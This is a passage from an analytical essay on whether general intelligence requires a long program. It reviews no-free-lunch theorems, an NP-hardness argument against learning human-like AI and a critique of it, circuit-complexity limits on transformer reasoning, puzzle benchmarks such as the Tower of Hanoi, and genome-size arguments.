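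The sequences that require a long predictor therefore take too long to compute for anyone to observe the process. Even at the 2ⁿ limit, computing the 100th bit takes 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second, and these sequences repeatedly exceed that limit. Legg's theorem therefore gives little reason to think that learning about the real world requires a long program. Whether a short program could do it with a realistic amount of computing and data is a separate question.

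### The no-free-lunch theorems

Another group of theorems seems to rule out general learners of any length. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that for any two learning algorithms, there are in a sense as many possible problems where the first does better on unseen data as problems where the second does. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, likewise proved that, averaged over all possible search problems, a method that climbs towards the highest point is no better at finding it than one that walks downhill.

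*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. On three mornings, someone guesses whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, based only on how it was on earlier mornings. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and none right in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is wrong half the time.

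The average gives all histories equal weight, which amounts to treating each morning as a fair coin flip. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this assumes from the start that learning is impossible. In such a world, a run of a million 1s would be no evidence about the next bit. They also cite Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), whose results on infinite sequences contradict the idea that all learners are equivalent. For every computable learner, another succeeds in all the same cases and more, so none is best.

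Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that he uses the equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not recommend them as a description of the world. An algorithm performs well when it matches the problems it is used on, and knowing that the world isn't random is not enough to identify which algorithm matches it. Researchers often choose an algorithm by cross-validation, keeping the one that does best on data held back from training. Averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst one would work equally well. He regards a preference for short programs as one more assumption, which is consistent with the theorems.

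He is right that every learner needs an assumption. But that assumption can be short, and the theorems do not determine how many real domains it can work in.

Goldfeder and colleagues go further, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This worry is reasonable, but it assumes that every task needs its own share. The rule for addition taught in school covers infinitely many sums without getting any longer. Hassabis rejects their view of generality but, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, agrees that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from.

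### How much structure real data share

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi et al., 2023) argues that real datasets share enough structure for one learner to work in many domains. It first restates the no-free-lunch result in terms of compression. A model that predicts a dataset's labels better than chance can also compress them, provided the dataset is large compared with the model. Random labels can almost never be compressed, so no model of limited size can do much better than guessing on a large random dataset.

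Real data compress better than random data. A standard compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the code needed to unpack it. The same data, randomly shuffled, compressed to 837 megabytes. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. The probability that random data would compress as well as the reviews is below 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

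The researchers next tested whether a learner built for one domain has a bias that suits others. They took tables of data, such as records of flight delays and clicks on adverts, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature. They then trained a small network designed for photographs on these images. It predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A mathematical guarantee based on the network's compressed size and training error accounted for most of this performance. The result is good evidence that a preference for simple solutions carries over between domains, at least for classification.

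Their GPT-2 experiment is less convincing about where the preference for simplicity comes from. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each version of the model and measured each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that repeats to produce it. The average was 98.4 for random sequences, 98.0 for untrained networks, and between 46 and 61 for trained ones. The untrained networks' preference for simplicity is statistically clear but tiny, so most of the preference in the trained models came from their training data.

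Goldblum and colleagues also combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a large one, ViT-B/16. A penalty discouraged the combined model from using the large network unless it helped to fit the data. They tested it on two small image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a large one, ImageNet:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
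| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination does about as well as the better network in two tests and scores three points lower in the third. This shows that nobody has to choose a network by hand for each amount of data. But all three tests involve classifying images, and the combined system stores both networks, so it looks more like a small ensemble of specialists than a single general mechanism.

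An ensemble can still have a short learning program. Picking one of 100 million designs takes only 27 bits. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picked the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, there is a 99% chance that its error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. They also cite a vision network, close to the best of its time, whose code fits in 280 characters. A short program could therefore search through specialised designs for each new domain, without anyone writing code for that domain. But it would have to train 100 million networks each time, which again takes a lot of computation.

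These experiments cannot show that all real data share the same structure, as the researchers acknowledge. Data with a short description can also be hard to learn, as Finzi and colleagues found when they trained language models on the cellular automaton rule 30. A program that tried all 256 rules of its kind would find rule 30 almost immediately, but like Levin search, this method is far too slow for longer rules.

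## Theory: the claim that learning human-like intelligence is computationally intractable

Even if a short program for general intelligence exists, finding it might take too long. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that no method, present or future, can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a realistic amount of time. The argument is about how long it takes to find a general system, so it would apply to long programs as well as short ones. The paper presents it as a mathematical proof. The mathematics is sound, but it does not apply to human behaviour in particular.

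### What "NP-hard" means

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million, but one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰, too many for any existing computer.

Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, the task is to find values for yes-or-no variables that meet every condition in a list, such as "A or not B or C". Checking an answer takes one pass through the list, but n variables have 2ⁿ possible combinations of values. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no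 NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved this, and the intractability results below all assume it.

### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. From these examples the engineer has to produce a program A of at most K bits that behaves in a roughly human way. The researchers call this problem AI-by-Learning. With a probability of at least δ(n), the engineer's method must find a program for which

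Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set that a person might show in situation s. The program therefore has to beat random guessing by a margin ε(n). Both δ and ε can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This requirement is very weak. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like in each situation, so that guessing succeeds 1% of the time. If n = 100 and the required margin over guessing is 1/n², a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time is good enough, and most attempts to find such a program are allowed to fail.

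The other conditions also make the engineer's task easier. The data contain no errors, the engineer can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a good enough program is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, building human-like AI from messy real data must be at least as hard. They call their result the Ingenia Theorem.

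### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction, which means that it shows how a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem already known to be hard. That problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. One can draw random examples, each consisting of a string x of n bits and a label that is 0 or 1. There is also a size limit k, and exactly one of two things is true:

- Some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
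- No program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^c), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

For n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the advantage over a coin flip in the second case is at most 2^(−100), which is far too small to detect. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that deciding which case holds is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart.

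Now suppose someone has a fast learning method M for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human response, and set K = k.
2. Run M many times on fresh examples, which produces one program per run.
3. Test each program on new examples and keep the most accurate one.
4. If its accuracy is clearly above 50%, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

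If the labels are predictable, each run has some probability of producing a program that beats guessing. If that probability is 1 in 100, all the runs in a batch of 1,000 fail only about once in 23,000 batches. A million test examples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from a coin flip. If the labels are unpredictable, M cannot produce a program that noticeably beats guessing, because no program within the size limit does. The procedure is therefore fast and almost always right. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, M cannot exist.

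Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may impress people in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because if engineers could learn each part quickly and combine the parts quickly, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

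### Human behaviour is only one source of examples

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the theorem is about a different problem from the one it is named after. In the reduction, M has to learn from whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which a method that learns human behaviour need not be able to do. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every source of examples that a computer can sample quickly, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed rules are not learnable. Human behaviour is a single source with a lot of structure; for example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

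The proof uses no facts about people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with any other task. Guerzhoy uses the task of classifying the photographs in ImageNet. The same steps then lead to the conclusion that learning to classify them is intractable, although a neural network did it well in 2012. They lead to the same conclusion about deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial to learn.

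Among the theorem's defenders, van Rooij and Guest come closest to answering Guerzhoy's objection, in a footnote to their preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They grant that AI systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks, but not across all domains. Classifying ImageNet is certainly a narrower task than human thought, but the reduction doesn't use the breadth of human thought either, since its "behaviours" are single bits. The brightness task also stays easy for images of any size, not just small ones. Guerzhoy's objection therefore succeeds. Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's in most respects, but it is harder in one, because the method has to work for every source of examples. The theorem thus sets no minimum on the computation needed to learn from people.

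The low bar also makes the theorem less plausible as a claim about people. A program can clear that bar by learning any reasonable share of human behaviour and guessing the rest. If 1% of situations are easy to learn, such as those that call for returning a greeting, the program beats chance by almost a percentage point. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems fail even this standard, which is hard to believe of language models, because they learn by predicting human text and do so far better than chance. No single system can strictly refute the theorem, because it describes how the required computation grows as situations get longer without limit. For the same reason, the theorem cannot give the amount of computation required at any particular length.

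### The role of the size limit

Even in Hirahara's hard cases, when the labels are predictable, a rule that fits them is easy to find. The label is 1 if an odd number of certain positions in the string contain a 1, and Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, quickly finds a rule of this kind. Writing the rule down takes about n bits, one per position to record whether it counts. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program could do the same job.

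So if Dr. Ingenia could use slightly more than n bits, these cases would be easy. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the engineer's available memory and mention that the engineer can buy more. Real developers rarely need the shortest program that works, and neural networks have far more parameters than such a limit would allow. The result still bears on the wider dispute, because a short general program could exist while people can find only long ones in reasonable time.

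If the learner's program doesn't have to be short, the best evidence that some rules are unlearnable comes from cryptography. If a code is secure, nobody can work out how to decrypt its messages by studying examples, however long a program they write. Researchers have found it much harder to derive the same conclusion from the usual belief that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) relies on two further unproven assumptions, one about cryptography and one about the length of logical proofs. Still, most computer scientists believe that secure codes exist, and therefore that some rules are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. The important question for AI is whether human behaviour depends on such rules.

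### Can the proof be repaired?

The best argument that general intelligence needs more complex algorithms than narrow AI starts from the generality of human thought. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can, and so can encrypt a message. If people can follow any rule, then human behaviour includes rules that no method can learn from examples, and a system that copied all human behaviour would have to learn them.

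Guerzhoy considers this repair and doubts that it works. People have little working memory, so they write down intermediate steps when they follow a long procedure. If the training data include those steps, learning may be much easier. A model trained on the carries in 82 + 78 has less to infer than one trained only on the answer, 160. If the data omit the steps, the task can become artificial. For example, no model can predict the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key and uses each key only once. But another person couldn't predict it either, so this failure doesn't show that the model lacks human-like intelligence.

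It is also unclear how many different algorithms people carry out. Most of the complicated ones probably exist as published code, and a learner trained on that code would not have to infer the algorithms from inputs and outputs. Anyone who wants to repair the proof by choosing an unlearnable subset of human behaviour therefore has to show that the subset matters.

A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has, and would have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning algorithm. Convolutional networks, for example, learn quickly from photographs because their design suits images. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no bias suits every problem, but some bias might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy acknowledges that researchers may never find such a bias, though nobody has proved that they can't.

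A 2024 summary of a talk by van Rooij, on the Dutch-language site Neerlandistiek, gives a milder version of the theorem, in which learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This version is compatible with Guerzhoy's point, since an inductive bias is an additional assumption. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, by van Rooij and Guest, was published in its final version in June 2026. It restates the strong claim, predicting that the sun will die before machine learning produces artificial general intelligence, but does not answer Guerzhoy.

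Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against the idea that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a method that provably finds its target in a realistic time. Guerzhoy agrees that no such proof exists. The theorem also undermines one common reason for confidence, the belief that a sufficiently good learner can learn anything from enough examples. But a forecast that AI will probably reach human level does not need a proof, just as engineers often expect a design to work without proving that it will.

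Evolution gives some reason to doubt that every route to general intelligence is intractable. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that a physical process on Earth has already produced beings with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions or something exponentially unlikely happened. This does not contradict the Ingenia Theorem, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour. It also does not show that general intelligence can be produced quickly, since a tractable process can still take billions of years.

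### Hard problems with easy cases

It is widely believed that no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but particular cases can still be easy. For example, a fast method solves any SAT problem in which every condition involves at most two variables. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia Theorem to declaring one specific SAT problem intractable because SAT in general is NP-hard. One would first have to show that the specific problem lacks structure that makes it easy.

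Approximate answers can also be easy to find. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but with ordinary distances on a map, a simple method quickly finds a trip at most twice as long as the shortest. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that a person or an AI may avoid a hard problem entirely. For instance, a delivery company could open a second depot instead of finding the perfect route. But approximation does not help with Perfect-vs-Chance, because even a slight advantage over guessing would be enough to solve the problem, so finding a program with that advantage must be hard too.

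NP-hard problems may have some very hard cases while nearly all the cases that come up in practice are easy. Researchers call this possibility Heuristica and have not ruled it out. In an earlier result that Hirahara cites, he and Nanashima showed that if problems in NP are easy on average, a fast learner exists for every source of examples that a reasonably small circuit can generate. The learner must be allowed to write programs longer than the shortest one that fits the examples. Perfect-vs-Chance could still be NP-hard in Heuristica.

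## Theory and tests: what step-by-step reasoning needs that pattern recognition does not

The theorems so far are about how long a general program must be and how hard it is to find. They don't cover how many steps the program must take in sequence each time it runs. Recognising a familiar pattern takes about the same number of steps every time, but working through a problem can take far more as the problem gets longer, even if the rule for each step is short.

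### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, it uses an operation called attention to gather information for each position in the text from other positions, then updates the numbers that represent that position. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a longer text adds parallel computation but no extra layers. A model with 50 layers does about 50 sequential rounds of computation for each word it outputs.

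A ball is under one of five identical cups in a row. Someone swaps two cups at a time, and the task is to say where the ball ends up. A program only has to store one number, the ball's position, and update it after each swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand updates.

The order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts in place 1, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 moves it to place 3. In the opposite order, it ends up in place 2. With only two cups, the order is irrelevant, because the ball is back where it started whenever the number of swaps is even. A network can therefore count the swaps all at once without tracking the ball through each one.

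A network can handle five cups faster by merging the swaps in pairs, all at the same time, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement of the cups. Each round of merging halves the list, so ten rounds reduce 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement. But the number of rounds still grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and nobody knows a way to keep it constant.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) compared several network designs on a close relative of this task. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and carries a memory forward, learned it with a single layer. Transformers with a fixed number of layers did not, and neither did state-space models, a newer design that also carries a memory forward but restricts how it is updated so that training can run in parallel. A small change to the design, letting the update rule depend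 on the input, enabled a state-space model to learn the task with one layer.

### Chain of thought as added computation

Computer scientists describe such limits with classes of problems. Here n is the length of the input, a circuit is a network of logic gates, and "polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of n.

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can solve. Some gates may test whether at least k of their inputs are 1.
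- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if the number of layers may grow in proportion to log n.
- L contains the problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to log n.
- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomially many steps.

Each class includes all the problems in the one before. Tracking the rearrangements of five objects is NC¹-complete, so a fixed-depth method for it would yield a fixed-depth method for every problem in NC¹. The result starts at five objects because rearrangements of fewer objects have a simpler algebraic structure that may allow shortcuts (Liu and Lee, 2026, *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*).

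*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of intermediate steps it writes before answering. The first row of the table comes from earlier work.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Every problem that needs a fixed amount of memory, including the cups |
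| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer because each word it writes becomes input for another pass through all its layers. In the cup game, it can write down the ball's position after each swap. Computing each new position then requires only the previous position and the current swap, which takes a few layers however long the game is.

The general proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and moves left or right one square at a time. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the new symbol and the move. To find the machine's current square, it adds up all the moves so far. For example, two moves right and one left put the machine one square to the right of its start. The transformer then looks up the last symbol written on that square and works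 out the next step. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related result, that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit of size T.

Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program on their tape. It follows that one transformer of fixed design can, with enough written steps, run any program in its prompt. As with Levin search, generality requires very little program length, but the transformer receives the program as input and doesn't have to search for it.

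### What the circuit results assume

The claim that a transformer needs written steps to track the cups depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes that difference as widely believed but unproven. If the two classes are equal, some fixed-depth circuit could track the cups. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues noted that nobody had proved that any problem in P lies outside TC⁰.

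Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved without this assumption that slightly more written steps always solve strictly more problems. For example, some problems with inputs of length n need more than any fixed multiple of n steps but can be solved in about n^1.01. The proof supposes that the two amounts solve the same problems. Adding blank symbols to the inputs then extends this equality to larger and larger numbers of steps, until it contradicts the time hierarchy theorem, by which computers can solve more problems in more time. So no fixed limit on reasoning length, such as n² steps, is enough for every solvable problem.

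The results also rely on an idealised transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use simplified attention and a modified way of rescaling numbers, and they need numerical precision that grows slightly with the length of the text.

More importantly, the limits apply to inputs of unbounded length. Merging swaps in pairs takes only 30 rounds for a billion swaps. If each round took three layers, a 90-layer transformer could track more swaps than it would ever be given in practice. So the theorem doesn't explain well why a large model loses track of a short list. It matters more for problems with no known method of this kind, such as working out everything that follows from a long list of if-then rules.

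### More depth without more parameters

A model can also take more steps without writing them out. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), running a block of L layers R times gives a depth of R × L without adding parameters. A 12-layer block that runs four times is 48 layers deep but has the parameters of 12. The loops have to run one after another, so four loops take about four times as long as one. In a standard implementation, they also need about four times as much memory to store earlier results.

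*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that a looped transformer can handle the cups task and also decide whether two points in a network are connected, if the number of loops grows in proportion to log n. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) analyses a design in which L loops are enough to find connections up to 3^L links long, so ten loops cover 59,049 links.

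Looping can need fewer rounds than chain of thought because each loop updates every position, while each chain-of-thought step adds one token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of rounds. With about log n rounds, they can also solve problems that chain of thought can't solve in as many steps, under standard assumptions.

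Both methods take steps in sequence. Running many short attempts in parallel is a poor substitute, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that one long chain of thought can be worth exponentially many short ones. Some very small models that solve abstract puzzles also use looping. This supports the view that a general system can differ from a narrow one mainly in how much computation it uses, since the extra depth adds almost nothing to the program.

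### What training actually finds

A design that can represent a method may still fail to learn it. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do without writing out steps. They trained small four-layer transformers on 19 tasks and gave 17 of these to five large language models with reasoning switched off. If membership in TC⁰ predicted which tasks are easy, 17 of the 19 should be easy. The small transformers learned only eight. The language models solved two of their 17 tasks on inputs of 128 items, the largest size tested.

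Predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable, but they were sometimes right for the wrong reason. One task was to decide whether a list contains an odd number of 1s, which is the two-cup game in another form. TC⁰ circuits can do this, yet the small transformers could not even fit their training examples, because training failed to find a solution that exists. This weakens any inference directly from circuit classes to what real models can do.

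In tests with real videos of cups, a model can sometimes find the right cup by its appearance, without following it. Google's Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on cup games in an existing video benchmark, but Liu and Lee noticed that some of the cups were transparent or looked different from the others. On the clips with three identical cups and at least one swap, the score fell to 31%, about the same as guessing.

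Liu and Lee then made 100 new videos with three identical cups or cards and five swaps, and every model they tested did about as well as chance. This demonstrates well that pattern recognition can be mistaken for tracking, but it tests the depth limit poorly, because five swaps of three objects need little depth and the models often misread the video. Some reported swaps that never happened. A model called Molmo2 scored above 90% after the researchers trained it to write out each object's path before answering.

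### The Tower of Hanoi

Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, propose measuring reasoning problems by the size and depth of the circuits that solve them. A program can calculate both measures for any given circuit, but no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, in every case. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions in any order, so the circuit's size is seven. Its depth is seven if the numbers are added one at a time, but three if they are added in pairs and the resulting sums are paired in the same way. Size and depth differ from program length because a short program can use a loop to describe a very large circuit.

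The Tower of Hanoi shows how far apart program length and number of steps can be. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The task is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The rule for solving it refers to itself:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, using this same rule.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
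3. Move the n − 1 disks from the spare peg onto it, using this same rule.

One disk takes one move, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. The rule for generating the moves fits in about 60 characters of Python, or under 500 bits, and works for any number of disks. A list of the moves, at three bits each, takes about 3,000 bits for ten disks and more than three million for twenty.

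The number of steps can grow more slowly than in the Tower of Hanoi. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. *LEAD* (2026), which tests language models on both puzzles, says the Checkers Jumping solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 for n = 10. Both puzzles have short rules, but only the Tower of Hanoi becomes impractical for any solver that has to list the moves.

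### Multiplication and the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested language models on problems with many steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The usual method needs nine single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers. If GPT-4 had made independent errors at a constant rate per product, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 39%. The steeper drop fits the researchers' view that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen in training. Merrill and Sabharwal note that GPT-4 also did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps.

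By 2025, companies were training models to write long chains of thought. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, a river-crossing puzzle and a block-stacking puzzle. They gradually made each puzzle larger. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving the models the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit in carrying out long procedures.

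Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that some of the tests could not measure reasoning. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers if the boat holds three people, yet the test marked models wrong for not solving these versions. The Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens to write each move. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves, they could write one.

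The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and the output limit does rule out the largest towers. But the models were already failing at around ten disks, which take 1,023 moves and fit comfortably within 64,000 tokens. Writing the program shows that a model can state a general rule, which is the part of the task that takes program length, but it doesn't test whether the model can carry out that rule.

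A small chance of error on each move better explains the failures at ten disks. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes all 1,023 moves about once in 29,000 attempts. At 99.9% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore look like a suddenly gained ability.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. It kept the tower at ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, which varied the number of steps without changing the puzzle. It also numbered the disks in random order to prevent models from reproducing a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed for large c, in a pattern consistent with small random errors building up.

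The same work also used one of Dziri's tasks, which is to choose numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. The solution keeps a running best total. At each step, the new total is whichever is larger, the previous total or the new number added to the total from two steps back. For the list 3, 5, 4, 1, the totals are 3, 5, 7 and 7. Even with detailed instructions in the prompt, the models became less accurate on longer lists, and the decline again matched the error model.

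These results from January 2026 make it unlikely that the tested models failed to understand the rule. Longer reasoning may still be possible, because models can make fewer errors or catch the ones they make. A model that can run code can avoid errors on the Tower of Hanoi even more simply, by running the 60-character program.

### Which parts of reasoning cost length and which cost steps

Reasoning requires variables, places that can hold any value. The Hanoi program has variables for the number of disks and the three pegs, so the same few lines move any stack from any peg to any other. A system without variables needs a separate instruction for each case. Including variables and look-up adds some length to a program, but leaving them out adds far more. Altabaa and colleagues proved how large the difference can be for a family of look-up tasks whose difficulty depends on a number m. In a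 programming language that can count earlier symbols but cannot look them up by their content, any program for the task has a size at least on the order of 2^m / m. A transformer can do the task with one attention unit whose width is proportional to m. For m = 20, ignoring constants, the program's size is at least about 52,000, while the attention unit's width is 20.

Each rule also adds to the program's length, but only once. A rule that uses variables covers new cases without making the program longer, as the Hanoi rule covers every number of disks. Ito and colleagues argue that learning an algorithm means separating out its individual functions and recombining them in new ways, which allows a few rules to cover many problems. The program length that generality requires then depends on how many rules the system has to store. The system can read some rules in a prompt or work them out from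 examples, so a wide range of tasks doesn't automatically require a long program.

Memory for intermediate results mostly requires more steps and storage. The program needs code to save a result and find it again, but that code stays the same size however many results there are. For ten disks, the Hanoi program makes 1,023 moves but never has to track more than about ten unfinished moves of smaller stacks at once.

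Search can replace a rule that the system doesn't have. The Tower of London, a similar puzzle from psychology, has three coloured balls on three pegs, which can hold three, two and one balls. *Think Fast* (2026) uses it to test how well language models plan without a chain of thought. It has no equally simple rule, but only 36 arrangements exist, and a short program can explore them in order of distance from the start until it reaches the goal. The same program solves the Tower of Hanoi without the rule. With ten disks, it may have to examine up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements, while the rule takes 1,023 moves. With twenty disks, it may have to examine almost 3.5 billion arrangements.

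A program that checks a step can often be short and run in few steps. To check that a Hanoi move is legal, it only has to compare the disk with the one it would land on. In one version of LEAD's tests, the model is given only the current arrangement and makes a single move. It doesn't need to remember earlier moves, but an undetected wrong move still affects everything after it. A legality check would catch illegal moves, but not legal moves in the wrong direction.

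In larger problems, search is practical only with good guesses about where to look, and the information needed to make those guesses can take up a lot of space. AlphaZero's search procedure is short, but the pattern-recognition network that suggests promising moves holds megabytes of information from its training. In AlphaZero, at least, most of the stored complexity is in recognising good moves, while the reasoning mainly adds computational steps.

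## Evidence from biology: genomes, brain regions and the cortex

The human brain is the best evidence that general intelligence can run at a practical speed, which Solomonoff induction and Levin search cannot do. The brain's inherited design has to fit in the genome, so its maximum length is known. Several researchers have used this limit to argue that general intelligence needs only a fairly short program.

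### How much a genome can hold

Human DNA consists of about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, so recording it takes two bits. Franz, who credits the argument to Berglas (2008), calculates the capacity of the whole genome as

3 × 10⁹ × 2 ÷ 8 ÷ 1,024² ≈ 715 megabytes

This figure includes the instructions for the liver and the skin as well as the brain, and the useful part is probably much smaller. *Human and Chimpanzee* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) reports that about 45% of the genome is transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves, and that well over 90% of these have no function. Franz concludes that an algorithm as general as human intelligence must be simple compared with modern software.

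A full list of the brain's connections would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Identifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a connection leads to takes 37 bits, so the full list takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain. A rule can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

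Small brains don't need such rules. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a table of every possible connection between them takes only about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome holds up to 200 million bits. Listing every case works when there are few of them, as with the addition table.

Across species, genome length is a poor guide to intelligence. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but Zador notes that the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as long as ours. Length only sets an upper bound on the information in a genome, and a genome full of repeats may compress to much less. Still, these comparisons give no evidence that a more general animal needs more DNA.

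### The difference between humans and chimpanzees

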